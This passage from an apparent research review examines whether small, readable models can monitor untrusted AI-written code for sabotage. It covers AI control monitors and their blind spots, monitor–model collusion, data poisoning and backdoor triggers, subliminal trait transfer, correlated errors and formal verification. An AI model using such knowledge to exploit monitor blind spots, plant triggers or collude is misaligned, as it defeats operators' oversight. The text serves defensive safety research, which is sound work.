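Every model struggled to find the right files, and for 38% of the vulnerabilities, none named a single correct one. A monitor would also lack the hint about which type of flaw to look for. Neef and colleagues found that such hints generally help. They gave six models four plugins for the website software WordPress, each with one known vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 found the vulnerability in 63% of attempts and Qwen 3.5, with 122 billion weights, in 35%. No model ever found the one in the fourth plugin. When Neef and colleagues repeated each request three times, the two Qwen models gave a consistent result only half the time, so a single report of no flaws from such a monitor would not be very reassuring.

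Li and colleagues measured the share of warnings that were false in 24 actively maintained projects or parts of projects. This is different from the false alarm rate. For five specialised tools that combine a language model with conventional analysis, between 81% and 100% of warnings were false. For Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, the share was 74% in C and C++ projects and 82% in Java projects.

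Codex did far better, with 9% and 32%, but it raised only 44 warnings across all the projects. Codex also judged which warnings were false, including its own. People checked 621 of these judgements and agreed with 94%, so the overall results are probably right. All the language models in this study were large commercial ones, so it gives little reason to expect fewer false warnings from small models on whole projects.

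### Filtering the warnings of other tools

A small model might do better at the narrower job of checking another tool's warnings. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroFalse*, gave ten models 58 CodeQL warnings from seven real projects, of which 23 pointed to real vulnerabilities and 35 were false. GPT-5 dismissed 32 of the false warnings and none of the real ones. The smallest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion weights and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. It dismissed 33 of the false warnings, but its scores imply that it also dismissed five real ones.

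The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few warnings. But dismissing a real warning is the more serious error for a monitor, and the small model made it while GPT-5 did not. The study's F1 score measures how well a model dismisses false warnings. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.52 when it saw only the warning and a few nearby lines of code, and 0.90 when it also received the path that the data took through the program and a checklist for that type of flaw. GPT-5 improved by almost as much, from 0.62 to 0.96. This fits Xu's finding that models often fail to use what they know until someone tells them what to check.

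A filter cannot recover what the first tool missed. In Li and colleagues' test, CodeQL found 37 of 265 known vulnerabilities, or 14%. If a small model then kept 18 of every 23 real warnings, as gpt-oss-20b did, the combination would find about 11% of the vulnerabilities. CodeQL also searches only for patterns that someone has written a rule for, so a new kind of sabotage would never reach the filter.

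### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues, who helped build OpenAI's automated code reviewer, report that it checks every code change proposed inside the company. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. They were fast but often missed how a change affected the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole *repository* (all of the project's files) and let it run the code. It then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which changing the threshold for flagging a problem could not have achieved alone. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

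#### Why OpenAI put precision first

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the loss that a correct comment prevents, $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the effort of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further harm that a wrong comment does. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a wrong comment wastes another 20. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is correct, the comment saves $60p - 10 - 20(1-p)$ minutes on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 37.5%.

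If catching sabotage saved 100 hours instead of one, a comment would be worth making whenever $p$ was above 0.5%. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs would therefore suppress many warnings that are worth reading when sabotage is a serious possibility. Engineers still have limited time to read warnings, so a monitor should rank them instead of simply hiding the uncertain ones.

In practice, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding model wrote entirely by itself. The person responsible then altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The last two figures are only a rough guide to the reviewer's precision, because people may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

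#### What happened when the reviewer had less computing

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computing the reviewer could spend on each change. They measured its recall on problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test could not measure recall on problems the earlier reviewer had missed. Even with a small fraction of the computing the coding model used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computing mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people.

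This suggests that checking code can take much less computing than writing it, but it doesn't show that a weak monitor can check a strong model. The reviewer and the coding model were the same underlying model doing different tasks, so the experiment limited the reviewer's computing but not its ability. The faster fall on model-written code is also discouraging, since a monitor for an untrusted model would mostly read such code.

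### What a high score means

A detector can score well on a test without recognising flaws if the flawed and harmless examples differ in some other way. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) describes a detector that had apparently learned to recognise where its training examples came from. It flagged 94% of 1,924 harmless functions that came from the same files as known flaws. Adding repaired versions of the flawed functions to the training data lowered this rate only to 90%.

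An improved version of the detector still did poorly on the most direct test, which compared its scores for a flawed function and the repaired version of that function. It scored the flawed version higher in 47.6% of 271 pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The test is demanding because a repair may change only a line or two, but a detector can't easily pass it by recognising the project or coding style.

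Nie and colleagues had a similar problem when they used only repaired functions as harmless examples. In most collections, a repair changes just a few lines, and their model learned shortcuts instead of what made the code unsafe. Some of the repairs also left the code insecure. The researchers had to add ordinary, well-tested functions and remove examples with wrong labels.

Tests of sabotage detection can mislead in the same way. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) found that simple features of the code outranked 20 of 24 open-weight models on a standard dataset. This was because people had written the honest programs and AI models had written the sabotaged ones, so signs of who wrote a program also revealed whether it was sabotaged.

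If a test uses code from unfamiliar projects, compares flawed code with its repaired version, and reports false alarms, a high score is good evidence that a model can recognise known types of flaw. It is weaker evidence that the model would notice sabotage, which may depend on the purpose of the task or fit no known type. To test for that, developers would need honest and sabotaged code written by the same author for the same tasks, so that the model has to detect the sabotage rather than differences between authors or tasks.

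### Would a transparent model do as well?

Dahiya and colleagues call their detector fully transparent because users can read all of its written reasoning. But that reasoning is part of the model's output and does not let people inspect the neurons and weights that produce the score. *SAGE* comes closer by picking out a sparse set of internal features that help reveal flaws. It applies a separate method to an ordinary model, so the model itself is no easier to read.

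The Antares results give some reason for hope because a model with 1 billion weights did a narrow security task about as well as a frontier model. A readable model might benefit from specialised training in the same way. But even Antares-350M, which was clearly worse than the larger Antares models, has several times as many nonzero weights as Gao and colleagues could keep readable. Steerling-8B is large enough but poor at programming. A direct test would be to train a readable model and a dense one on the same flaws, run them with the same computing budget, and compare how many flaws they catch at a false alarm rate that engineers could handle.

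## Could the monitor and the model it watches fail together?

A monitor and the model it watches can fail together because they collude, because they make the same mistakes, or because the stronger model finds outputs that the monitor misjudges. Inspecting the monitor helps most against *collusion*, where the monitor deliberately lets harmful output through. It helps less against *correlated errors*, which are unintended mistakes that two models tend to make on the same inputs. Even a completely readable monitor that contains nothing working against its operators can fail to recognise dangerous code.

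A stronger model can exploit a monitor's blind spots without the monitor's cooperation, so a catch rate measured on a mix of flaws may not hold against it. Suppose a monitor always catches seven kinds of flaw and always misses three others. It catches 70% of sabotage divided evenly among the ten kinds, but none if the untrusted model uses only the three it misses. Inspection can reveal some blind spots in advance, as it did for the bracket circuit that fails on long lists, but operators still have to fix them or cover them another way. They also have to keep the monitor's weights away from the untrusted model, which might be able to inspect them too.

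### What collusion requires

A monitor can collude with the model it watches only if it is inclined to help that model, can recognise that model's output, and can coordinate with it. To rule out collusion, operators only have to show that one of these conditions is missing. Nobody has published a test of a readable monitor, so the case that any of them is missing rests on argument.

A disposition to favour another AI system is the hardest thing to rule out in a monitor. Nobody knows in general what a disposition looks like in a network's weights, so an inspector would have to understand the whole model to be sure it had none, and nobody can do that yet. A model that can only complete short pieces of Python is probably too limited to favour another AI system, but this argument depends on the monitor being weak, so it becomes less convincing as the monitor improves.

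Recognition is more concrete, because it requires a signal inside the monitor that distinguishes the untrusted model's code from everyone else's and lowers its score. An inspector could look for such a signal and switch it off to see whether the scores change. But a monitor may learn to recognise authors for innocent reasons, as it could from the dataset that Debsarkar and Nahata examined. If the honest and sabotaged code in the training data came from the same authors, recognising them would do little to help the monitor tell the two kinds of code apart, so finding such a signal would be a reason for suspicion.

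Coordination between the two models is the easiest cause of joint failure to restrict, because it depends largely on the software around the monitor. A monitor that reads one code change, outputs one number and keeps no memory cannot negotiate with the untrusted model. If the untrusted model never sees the scores, the monitor cannot use them to reply to it either. Engineers can check these facts without understanding the monitor's internals.

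The code change itself still carries information from the untrusted model to the monitor. It could contain a signal if both models already recognized some pattern as a signal. Two copies of a capable model might independently settle on the same pattern, but a capable model and a small one with different training are much less likely to. Someone could also have trained the monitor to give a low score whenever a certain marker appears, which would work even if the monitor had no disposition to help anyone. A convincing argument that the models won't collude therefore has to cover how the monitor was made.

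### Why small size does not prove a clean origin

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model to react to the trigger. The evidence suggests that learning from less text does not make a small model safer from this attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and elsewhere trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They added training documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. The result depended on the number of these documents rather than their share of the training text, since 250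 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

A small model was therefore about as easy to poison as a large one. Its training text is shorter, but the model with 600 million weights still needed about 12 billion tokens, far more than people can read. The experiment did not include models as small as Gao and colleagues' readable ones, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is unusually obvious. A different backdoor, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training a larger model on clean text.

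Backdoors in code models can be much less obvious. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 5% of the examples used to train three models of about 7 billion weights each to design computer chips. When a request contained a trigger, such as the word "security", the models were supposed to add two lines that secretly copied data passing through the chip. They did so 82% to 100% of the time, and the added lines did not make the designs fail their functional tests.

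Filtering the training data is not a complete answer either. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) used a code model with 1.5 billion weights to test a method for finding poisoned examples. The method's best settings depended on details of the attack that a developer would not normally know, such as how much of the data was poisoned.

Inspecting the finished monitor could help, but the usual searches would miss a backdoor if the test text lacked its trigger. An inspector would have to start from the weights instead, which is more feasible in a weight-sparse model than in a dense one.

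### Traits that pass through training data

A monitor can also acquire an unwanted trait from another model without anyone planting it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction or any mention of cats.

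Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same base model. The original explanation was that two models with the same starting weights respond similarly to training, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million sequences of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student based on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the one based on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent.

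*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference even if the two don't share a starting point. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points. In separate experiments where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a Pythia model with 160 million weights picked up little from larger Pythia teachers, which is mildly reassuring for small monitors.

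Researchers disagree about which training methods allow transfer. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. Transfer in their experiments also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when it received the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to its original 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which uses a stronger way of giving the teacher a trait, also found that LoRA was unnecessary. Developers therefore can't rely on training all the weights to prevent transfer.

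Ordinary text appears to carry biases between model families more easily than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a simple set of concise answers passed biases from one family to another, and none of the defences the researchers tried could reliably detect the biases in the text.

Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, but more important traits can pass too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to general instructions became about 17 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, a skill the teacher had learned. A student with a different base model did not improve. The study also reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student.

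### Which mistakes models share

Even if a monitor has a clean origin, it may miss the same flaws as other models. Suppose a company runs two monitors, each of which misses 30% of sabotage, and its engineers read whatever either monitor flags. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the sabotage. If the misses overlap completely, both miss 30%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, if each monitor has miss rate $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

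$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

The same problem can arise between a monitor and the model it watches. If both have learned to treat an unsafe coding pattern as safe, the untrusted model may use it in a function by mistake, and the monitor will approve the function. Deliberate sabotage is different because the untrusted model can recognize the flaw, but the monitor may still miss it.

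Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far shared mistakes bias one model's judgement of another. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore use

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

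If those two models actually agreed in this sense on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Researchers gave 39 models thousands of difficult questions, first as multiple choice, to measure the similarity between models ($\kappa$), and then without answer choices. Nine judge models marked the free answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A monitor that resembles the model it watches may therefore be too lenient, even without any disposition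 to collude.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

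Adding more judges doesn't help much if they share their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is approximately

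$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

The study closest to code monitoring is *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), in which three models reviewing code consistently missed the same four classes of vulnerability. One class involved data fields that nobody could tell were for internal use only from the code alone. The study suggests that the models missed two other classes partly because the prompt directed them towards a different kind of flaw. Operators may therefore create a shared blind spot by giving several monitors the same instructions.

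#### Are small models more independent?

The best evidence that a small monitor would make different mistakes from the model it watches comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models which of two responses was better. The errors of three frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, while the correlation between frontier models and open models with 4 to 9 billion weights was only 0.07. If two monitors each missed 30% of sabotage, about 21% would get past both at the higher correlation and about 10% at the lower one.

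But the small models were much less accurate, averaging 66% compared with 89% for the six frontier models. These averages imply that when one frontier model is wrong, another is also wrong about half the time, and a small model about 43% of the time. The small model is therefore only slightly more likely than a second frontier model to correct the mistake. It also disagrees with about a third of the frontier model's correct decisions. Low correlation is useful only if the monitor is accurate enough for its disagreements to be good evidence of a mistake, and improving the monitor may make its mistakes more like those of other models.

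#### Does a different architecture help?

A weight-sparse monitor's unusual design may not make its errors very unusual if it learns from the same data as other models. The clearest comparisons come from image recognition. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks with the same architecture but very different training images shared fewer errors than two networks with different architectures and the same training images. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), changing the architecture made about as little difference to the networks' errors as random variation in the graphics chips. The main reason seems to be that some images are easy for every network and others are hard for every network.

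Language models show a similar but less direct pattern. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 40%. Goel and colleagues suspect that switching from the transformer to Mamba, a different architecture, may not be enough to make models' errors diverse. Gao and colleagues' sparse model and comparable dense models also made the same mistake with long nested lists.

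Severely restricting the monitor's architecture might do more to reduce shared errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports that an image transformer shared fewer errors with a tightly constrained network than with an ordinary one. Weight sparsity is also a severe restriction, but nobody has measured whether it reduces shared errors in a code monitor. Developers who want independent errors have better reason to change the training data than to rely on the architecture.

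### Monitors that learn from larger models

Developers of small monitors often take their training data from larger models instead, because expert labels are expensive and examples of sabotage are scarce. Wei and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both used distillation for their vulnerability detectors. It can make a small model much more useful, but it can also pass on the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher labels a certain kind of flaw harmless, the monitor learns to do the same, and the two models' misses get closer to the complete overlap in the example.

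Checking the teacher's answers, as Nie and colleagues did, removes many of its errors but not necessarily its other traits. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviours could pass to a student through filtered records. The untrusted model, or any model with the same base, is therefore a particularly bad teacher for the monitor. A teacher from another family is safer, but the experiments with ordinary text suggest that some risk remains.

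A larger model has less influence over its monitor when it only labels the training text than when it writes it, but the choice of examples can also pass on a trait. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* describes a method that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. It keeps only the pairs for which a model with the trait prefers the better answer more strongly than the same model does without the trait. Training on these pairs can pass on the trait even though the text is unchanged. An untrusted model should therefore not choose its monitor's training examples either. In a model such as Steerling-8B, the concept labels that engineers use to understand it come from another AI system and could contain that system's mistakes.

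Inspecting the monitor also depends on a larger model when that model explains the monitor's parts, as in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work on single weights. An untrusted model could describe a harmful part as harmless. The best protection is to test every explanation with software, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do, but a false explanation could still pass if the test included no files with a backdoor's trigger.

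## What can be proved about a small transparent model?

Researchers can prove exact statements about very small transformers, and about a single circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 if they first rebuild the model for that purpose. Nobody can yet prove that a monitor catches sabotage, because a proof needs a precise definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for sabotage.

A test shows how a model behaved on the inputs someone tried, while a proof covers every input in a declared set. Inspectors would like this certainty about backdoors, because their test files may all lack the trigger. Proofs are possible because a network with fixed weights is an exact calculation, however long. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, much like an ordinary program. To prove something about a network, researchers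 have to declare the set of inputs and write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the model must do.

Testing can miss many failures that a proof would rule out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a search for circuits in small image-recognition networks that give nearly the same output as the whole network. When circuits were accepted because they agreed with the network on sample images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of them, depending on the network, also agreed on every slightly altered version of those images. Requiring software to prove this agreement raised the share to 100%, and the circuits were only slightly larger. But for one set of photographs, finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a tested one.

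Hadad and colleagues also ran a check much like the stricter test that a commenter proposed for Drori's circuits. They let the discarded parts of the network take any values that slightly altered images could produce. Circuits found by fixing those parts at their average values, as Gao and colleagues do, passed this check 33% to 63% of the time.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

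In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the idea of turning an explanation of a network into a proof about it. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention step and no neurons, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task can be specified in one line and has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. For each model, they wanted to prove a statement such as "this model is right on at least 95% of all inputs".

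The simplest proof is by brute force, running the model on all 16.8 million lists and counting the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.9% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64. Brute force is infeasible for a code monitor, because a 256-token code change could take 10⁷⁶⁸ forms even if there were only 1,000 possible tokens.

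Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the models work. Gross and colleagues found that attention favours larger numbers and that the model copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. With the list 31, 30, 20, 10, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention, the 30 gets nearly all the rest, and the model answers 31. With 31, 30, 30, 30, the 31 still gets 53%.

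With this explanation, a proof can be completed without checking most of the lists. Attention averages what it copies, so a list of four different numbers behaves like a blend of simpler lists. If the model is right on the simpler lists made from 30, 12, 7 and 20, such as (30, 12, 12, 20) and (30, 7, 7, 20), it must also be right on (30, 12, 7, 20). Gross and colleagues therefore needed to check only lists with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers has little effect on the model's output, so they assumed the worst order instead of checking every one.

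Because numbers well below the largest get very little attention, an even shorter proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst about the effect of copying any of them.

| Proof | Operations per model | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |

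The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely on more pessimistic assumptions. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, and generally found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate explanation tended to give stronger guarantees.

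Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares two explanations of how small networks learn a type of algebra. For one network, a proof based on the better explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on the other could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. Grading an explanation this way is much stricter than checking whether a description fits the text that activates a neuron.

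### How small errors add up

Every explanation leaves out details that seem too small to matter. Their effects often cancel out in a test, but researchers writing a proof have to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless they can show otherwise. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the tables of weights that together determine attention. Each simplification was nearly exact, but the worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

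The problem gets worse in models with many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is the error that the explanation of this layer adds. Suppose every layer can double a difference and every explanation adds an error of 0.1. The bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three, but 102.3 after ten. The real error might still be tiny, but the proof cannot rule out a large one.

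People had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build such proofs automatically from a separate tool trained to explain the model. For small language models that write children's stories, the method gives useful bounds for single layers of neurons but not for a whole model.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reached a similar limit with GPT-2. They bounded how far each layer could differ from a readable replacement when the input varies slightly. Their software cannot yet handle the full model, so they had to treat each layer separately. The differences grew in later layers. Training one replacement to be easy to verify cut its bound by about 90%, so developers may be able to train for provability as well as readability. But when an input changed slightly, only two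 or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the most active. Ladner and Althoff mainly blame GPT-2 itself, whose predictions also change easily.

Weight sparsity might make such proofs easier, since a neuron with nine inputs has fewer small errors to add up than one with thousands, but these studies did not test that. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that work on compact proofs and provable circuits is still confined to small models.

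### Verifying one circuit

A developer can avoid many of these difficulties by proving something about a single circuit instead of a whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The specification is a short program that finds the opening mark and returns its type. It covers only the choice between a single and a double mark, not the other tokens the model might predict.

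Somani defines four properties that a circuit should have. Let $D$ be the declared set of inputs, $C(x)$ the circuit's choice on input $x$, and $P(x)$ the choice of the short program.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | $C(x) = P(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ |
| Invariance | $C(x) = C(x')$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ only in details that should not matter, such as the quoted words |
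| Edge necessity | for each connection in the circuit, removing it changes the choice on at least one $x$ in $D$ |
| Robustness | the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to $\varepsilon$ |

Edge necessity rules out explanations padded with connections that do nothing, but it does not show that the circuit is the smallest possible.

Somani first verified all four properties in a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The circuit for quotation marks has three connections, and one for matching square and curly brackets has six. Somani checked the claims with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples and can establish that none exist. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so Somani could have confirmed equivalence by running them all. That approach would not work for robustness, which covers infinitely many small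 changes.

#### The certified radius

Robustness has a simple formula if the model calculates its final scores by only multiplying and adding. Let $r$ be the final list of numbers in the residual stream. The score of token $t$ is

$$\ell_t(r) = u_t \cdot r + b_t$$

where $u_t$ is the token's list of output weights and $b_t$ is a constant. If the circuit prefers token $y$ to token $t$, its margin is $m = \ell_y(r) - \ell_t(r)$. Now add a change $\eta$ to $r$, with no entry of $\eta$ larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The new margin is

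$$m + (u_y - u_t)\cdot\eta \;\ge\; m - \varepsilon\,\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1$$

The last term contains the *L1 distance* between the two lists of output weights, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The margin shrinks by the full amount when every entry of $\eta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the most damaging sign. The choice is therefore safe exactly when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the *certified radius*

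$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1}$$

If there are several alternative tokens, the radius is the smallest of these ratios.

Suppose the residual stream has three channels with values (1, 0, 1), and both constants are zero. The output weights are (2, −1, 0.5) for a single quotation mark and (0.5, 1, 0) for a double one. The scores are 2.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 2. The weights differ by 1.5, 2 and 0.5, so the L1 distance is 4 and the certified radius is 2/4 = 0.5. The most damaging change of size 0.5 turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and both scores become 0.75. Any smaller change leaves the single mark with the higher score.

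The certified radius applies to numbers inside the model, not to the text it reads. A monitor with a large radius could tolerate small disturbances in its final calculation, but changing one word in a file might move those numbers far beyond the radius.

#### From 8,000 parameters to the size of GPT-2

The same approach failed on a model the size of GPT-2, because its attention steps produce formulas too complicated for the solver. Somani therefore trained the model further so that all 25 of its normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream, could be removed. Removing them raised the loss by only 0.0087. Somani then replaced an attention step with a short readable program that selects tokens by their identity and position, and retrained only the weights that carry the program's result.

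The final circuit's three connections run from the input to the first layer of neurons, from that layer to the readable program, and from the program to the scores. Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks has broadly the same layout. Somani verified all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The smallest certified radius was 0.015, about 5% of the typical spread of the numbers near the model's output.

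These results are exact, but they apply only to the model that Somani rebuilt, so they do not show that the original closed quotations in the same way. Somani also used the same 1,280 prompts to build the circuit, and the solver found an input outside this set on which the circuit fails. A developer who used this method to build a monitor would have to deploy the rebuilt version, since the proof would not apply to the original.

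#### A readable part that the model does not need

Somani's early attempts show how a proof about a readable component could mislead operators if the model doesn't use that component. After readable programs replaced attention steps in the 8,000-parameter model, ordinary retraining restored its performance. But the model had learned to do the task without the programs, so removing them made no difference. When Somani changed the training to make the replaced steps matter, the model used a different attention step instead.

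The larger model had a backup route before any retraining. With both relevant attention heads (separate units that each perform an attention step) switched off, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right. Retraining the whole model extended the backup route to the other 24. Somani partly solved this problem by freezing every weight outside the readable programs. Training then cannot create a new bypass, because the model with the programs switched off is identical before and after training. But the old route remains, and the finished model still gets 1,256 prompts right without the programs.

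The same thing could happen in a monitor. Operators might verify a readable component that appears to set the suspicion score, while other parts of the model produce most of the scores. Before relying on a proof about that component, they would need to switch it off and confirm that the scores change.

#### A similar task that needed every attention head

Matching brackets is almost the same task as matching quotation marks, but in the larger model Somani could not find a small circuit that did it perfectly. One candidate was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and a later one on 255 of 256. Another circuit got all 512 prompts in a third test right, but it explains very little because it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The two tasks need the same algorithm, so the difference seems to come from how the model happened to distribute the computation across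 its parts. A developer may therefore be unable to tell in advance which behaviours of a dense monitor will have short proofs.

Weight-sparse models may be a better starting point, because training already pushes each behaviour into fewer parts. Somani suggests testing this, and has tried a simpler kind of check on circuits from Gao and colleagues' work. Somani trained a small network to imitate each circuit, then used a solver to check whether a short program explained the imitation exactly. The programs for quotation marks and brackets both matched every example in the data, but the solver found an error in the quotation program that the examples had not revealed. Given the three-symbol input `!"!`, the program gave a double closing mark and the circuit gave a single one. The solver confirmed the bracket program for every input in a limited set.

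### Nobody can write down what sabotage is

Better proof methods would not settle what to prove about a monitor. Nobody has a formal definition of sabotaged code, so "give sabotaged code a high score" is not a complete specification in the way that "close the quotation with the mark that opened it" is.

Bollig describes the same problem for image recognition. It is extremely hard to write a rule for when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. Likewise, if developers had a definition of sabotage that a computer could check, they could use it directly as the monitor, as Xu did with the 20-line program for leaked data.

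Sabotage is arguably harder to define than a dog because it depends on intent, which may not be evident from the code. According to GitHub's report *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), investigators of suspected backdoors therefore need other evidence, such as a hijacked account. A specification that refers only to the code and the task cannot include such evidence.

A collection of labelled examples cannot replace a specification. Developers could prove that a monitor flags 60 of 100 known cases of sabotage, but running it on all 100 would tell them the same thing. They could instead try to prove properties of the code under review, but that also requires a specification.

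Some useful properties of a monitor don't require a definition of sabotage. Bollig gives the example of a fair credit model, which must not use sensitive information about the applicant. A similar specification for a monitor might be that changing only the author's name never changes the score, for any file of up to 256 tokens. Another might be that rewriting the comments never lowers the score by more than 0.1. A proof of the second property would rule out every trigger in the comments that lowers the score by more than 0.1, including triggers no inspector had thought of.

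Proofs like these could support the claim that a monitor is not working against its operators, but they would be little evidence of how much sabotage it catches. Requiring a monitor to ignore comments, for example, might even make it catch less, because a comment that contradicts the code beneath it is a reasonable cause for suspicion. Current methods are also far from proving such a property for every possible 256-token file.

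### Hidden behaviour that inspection cannot find

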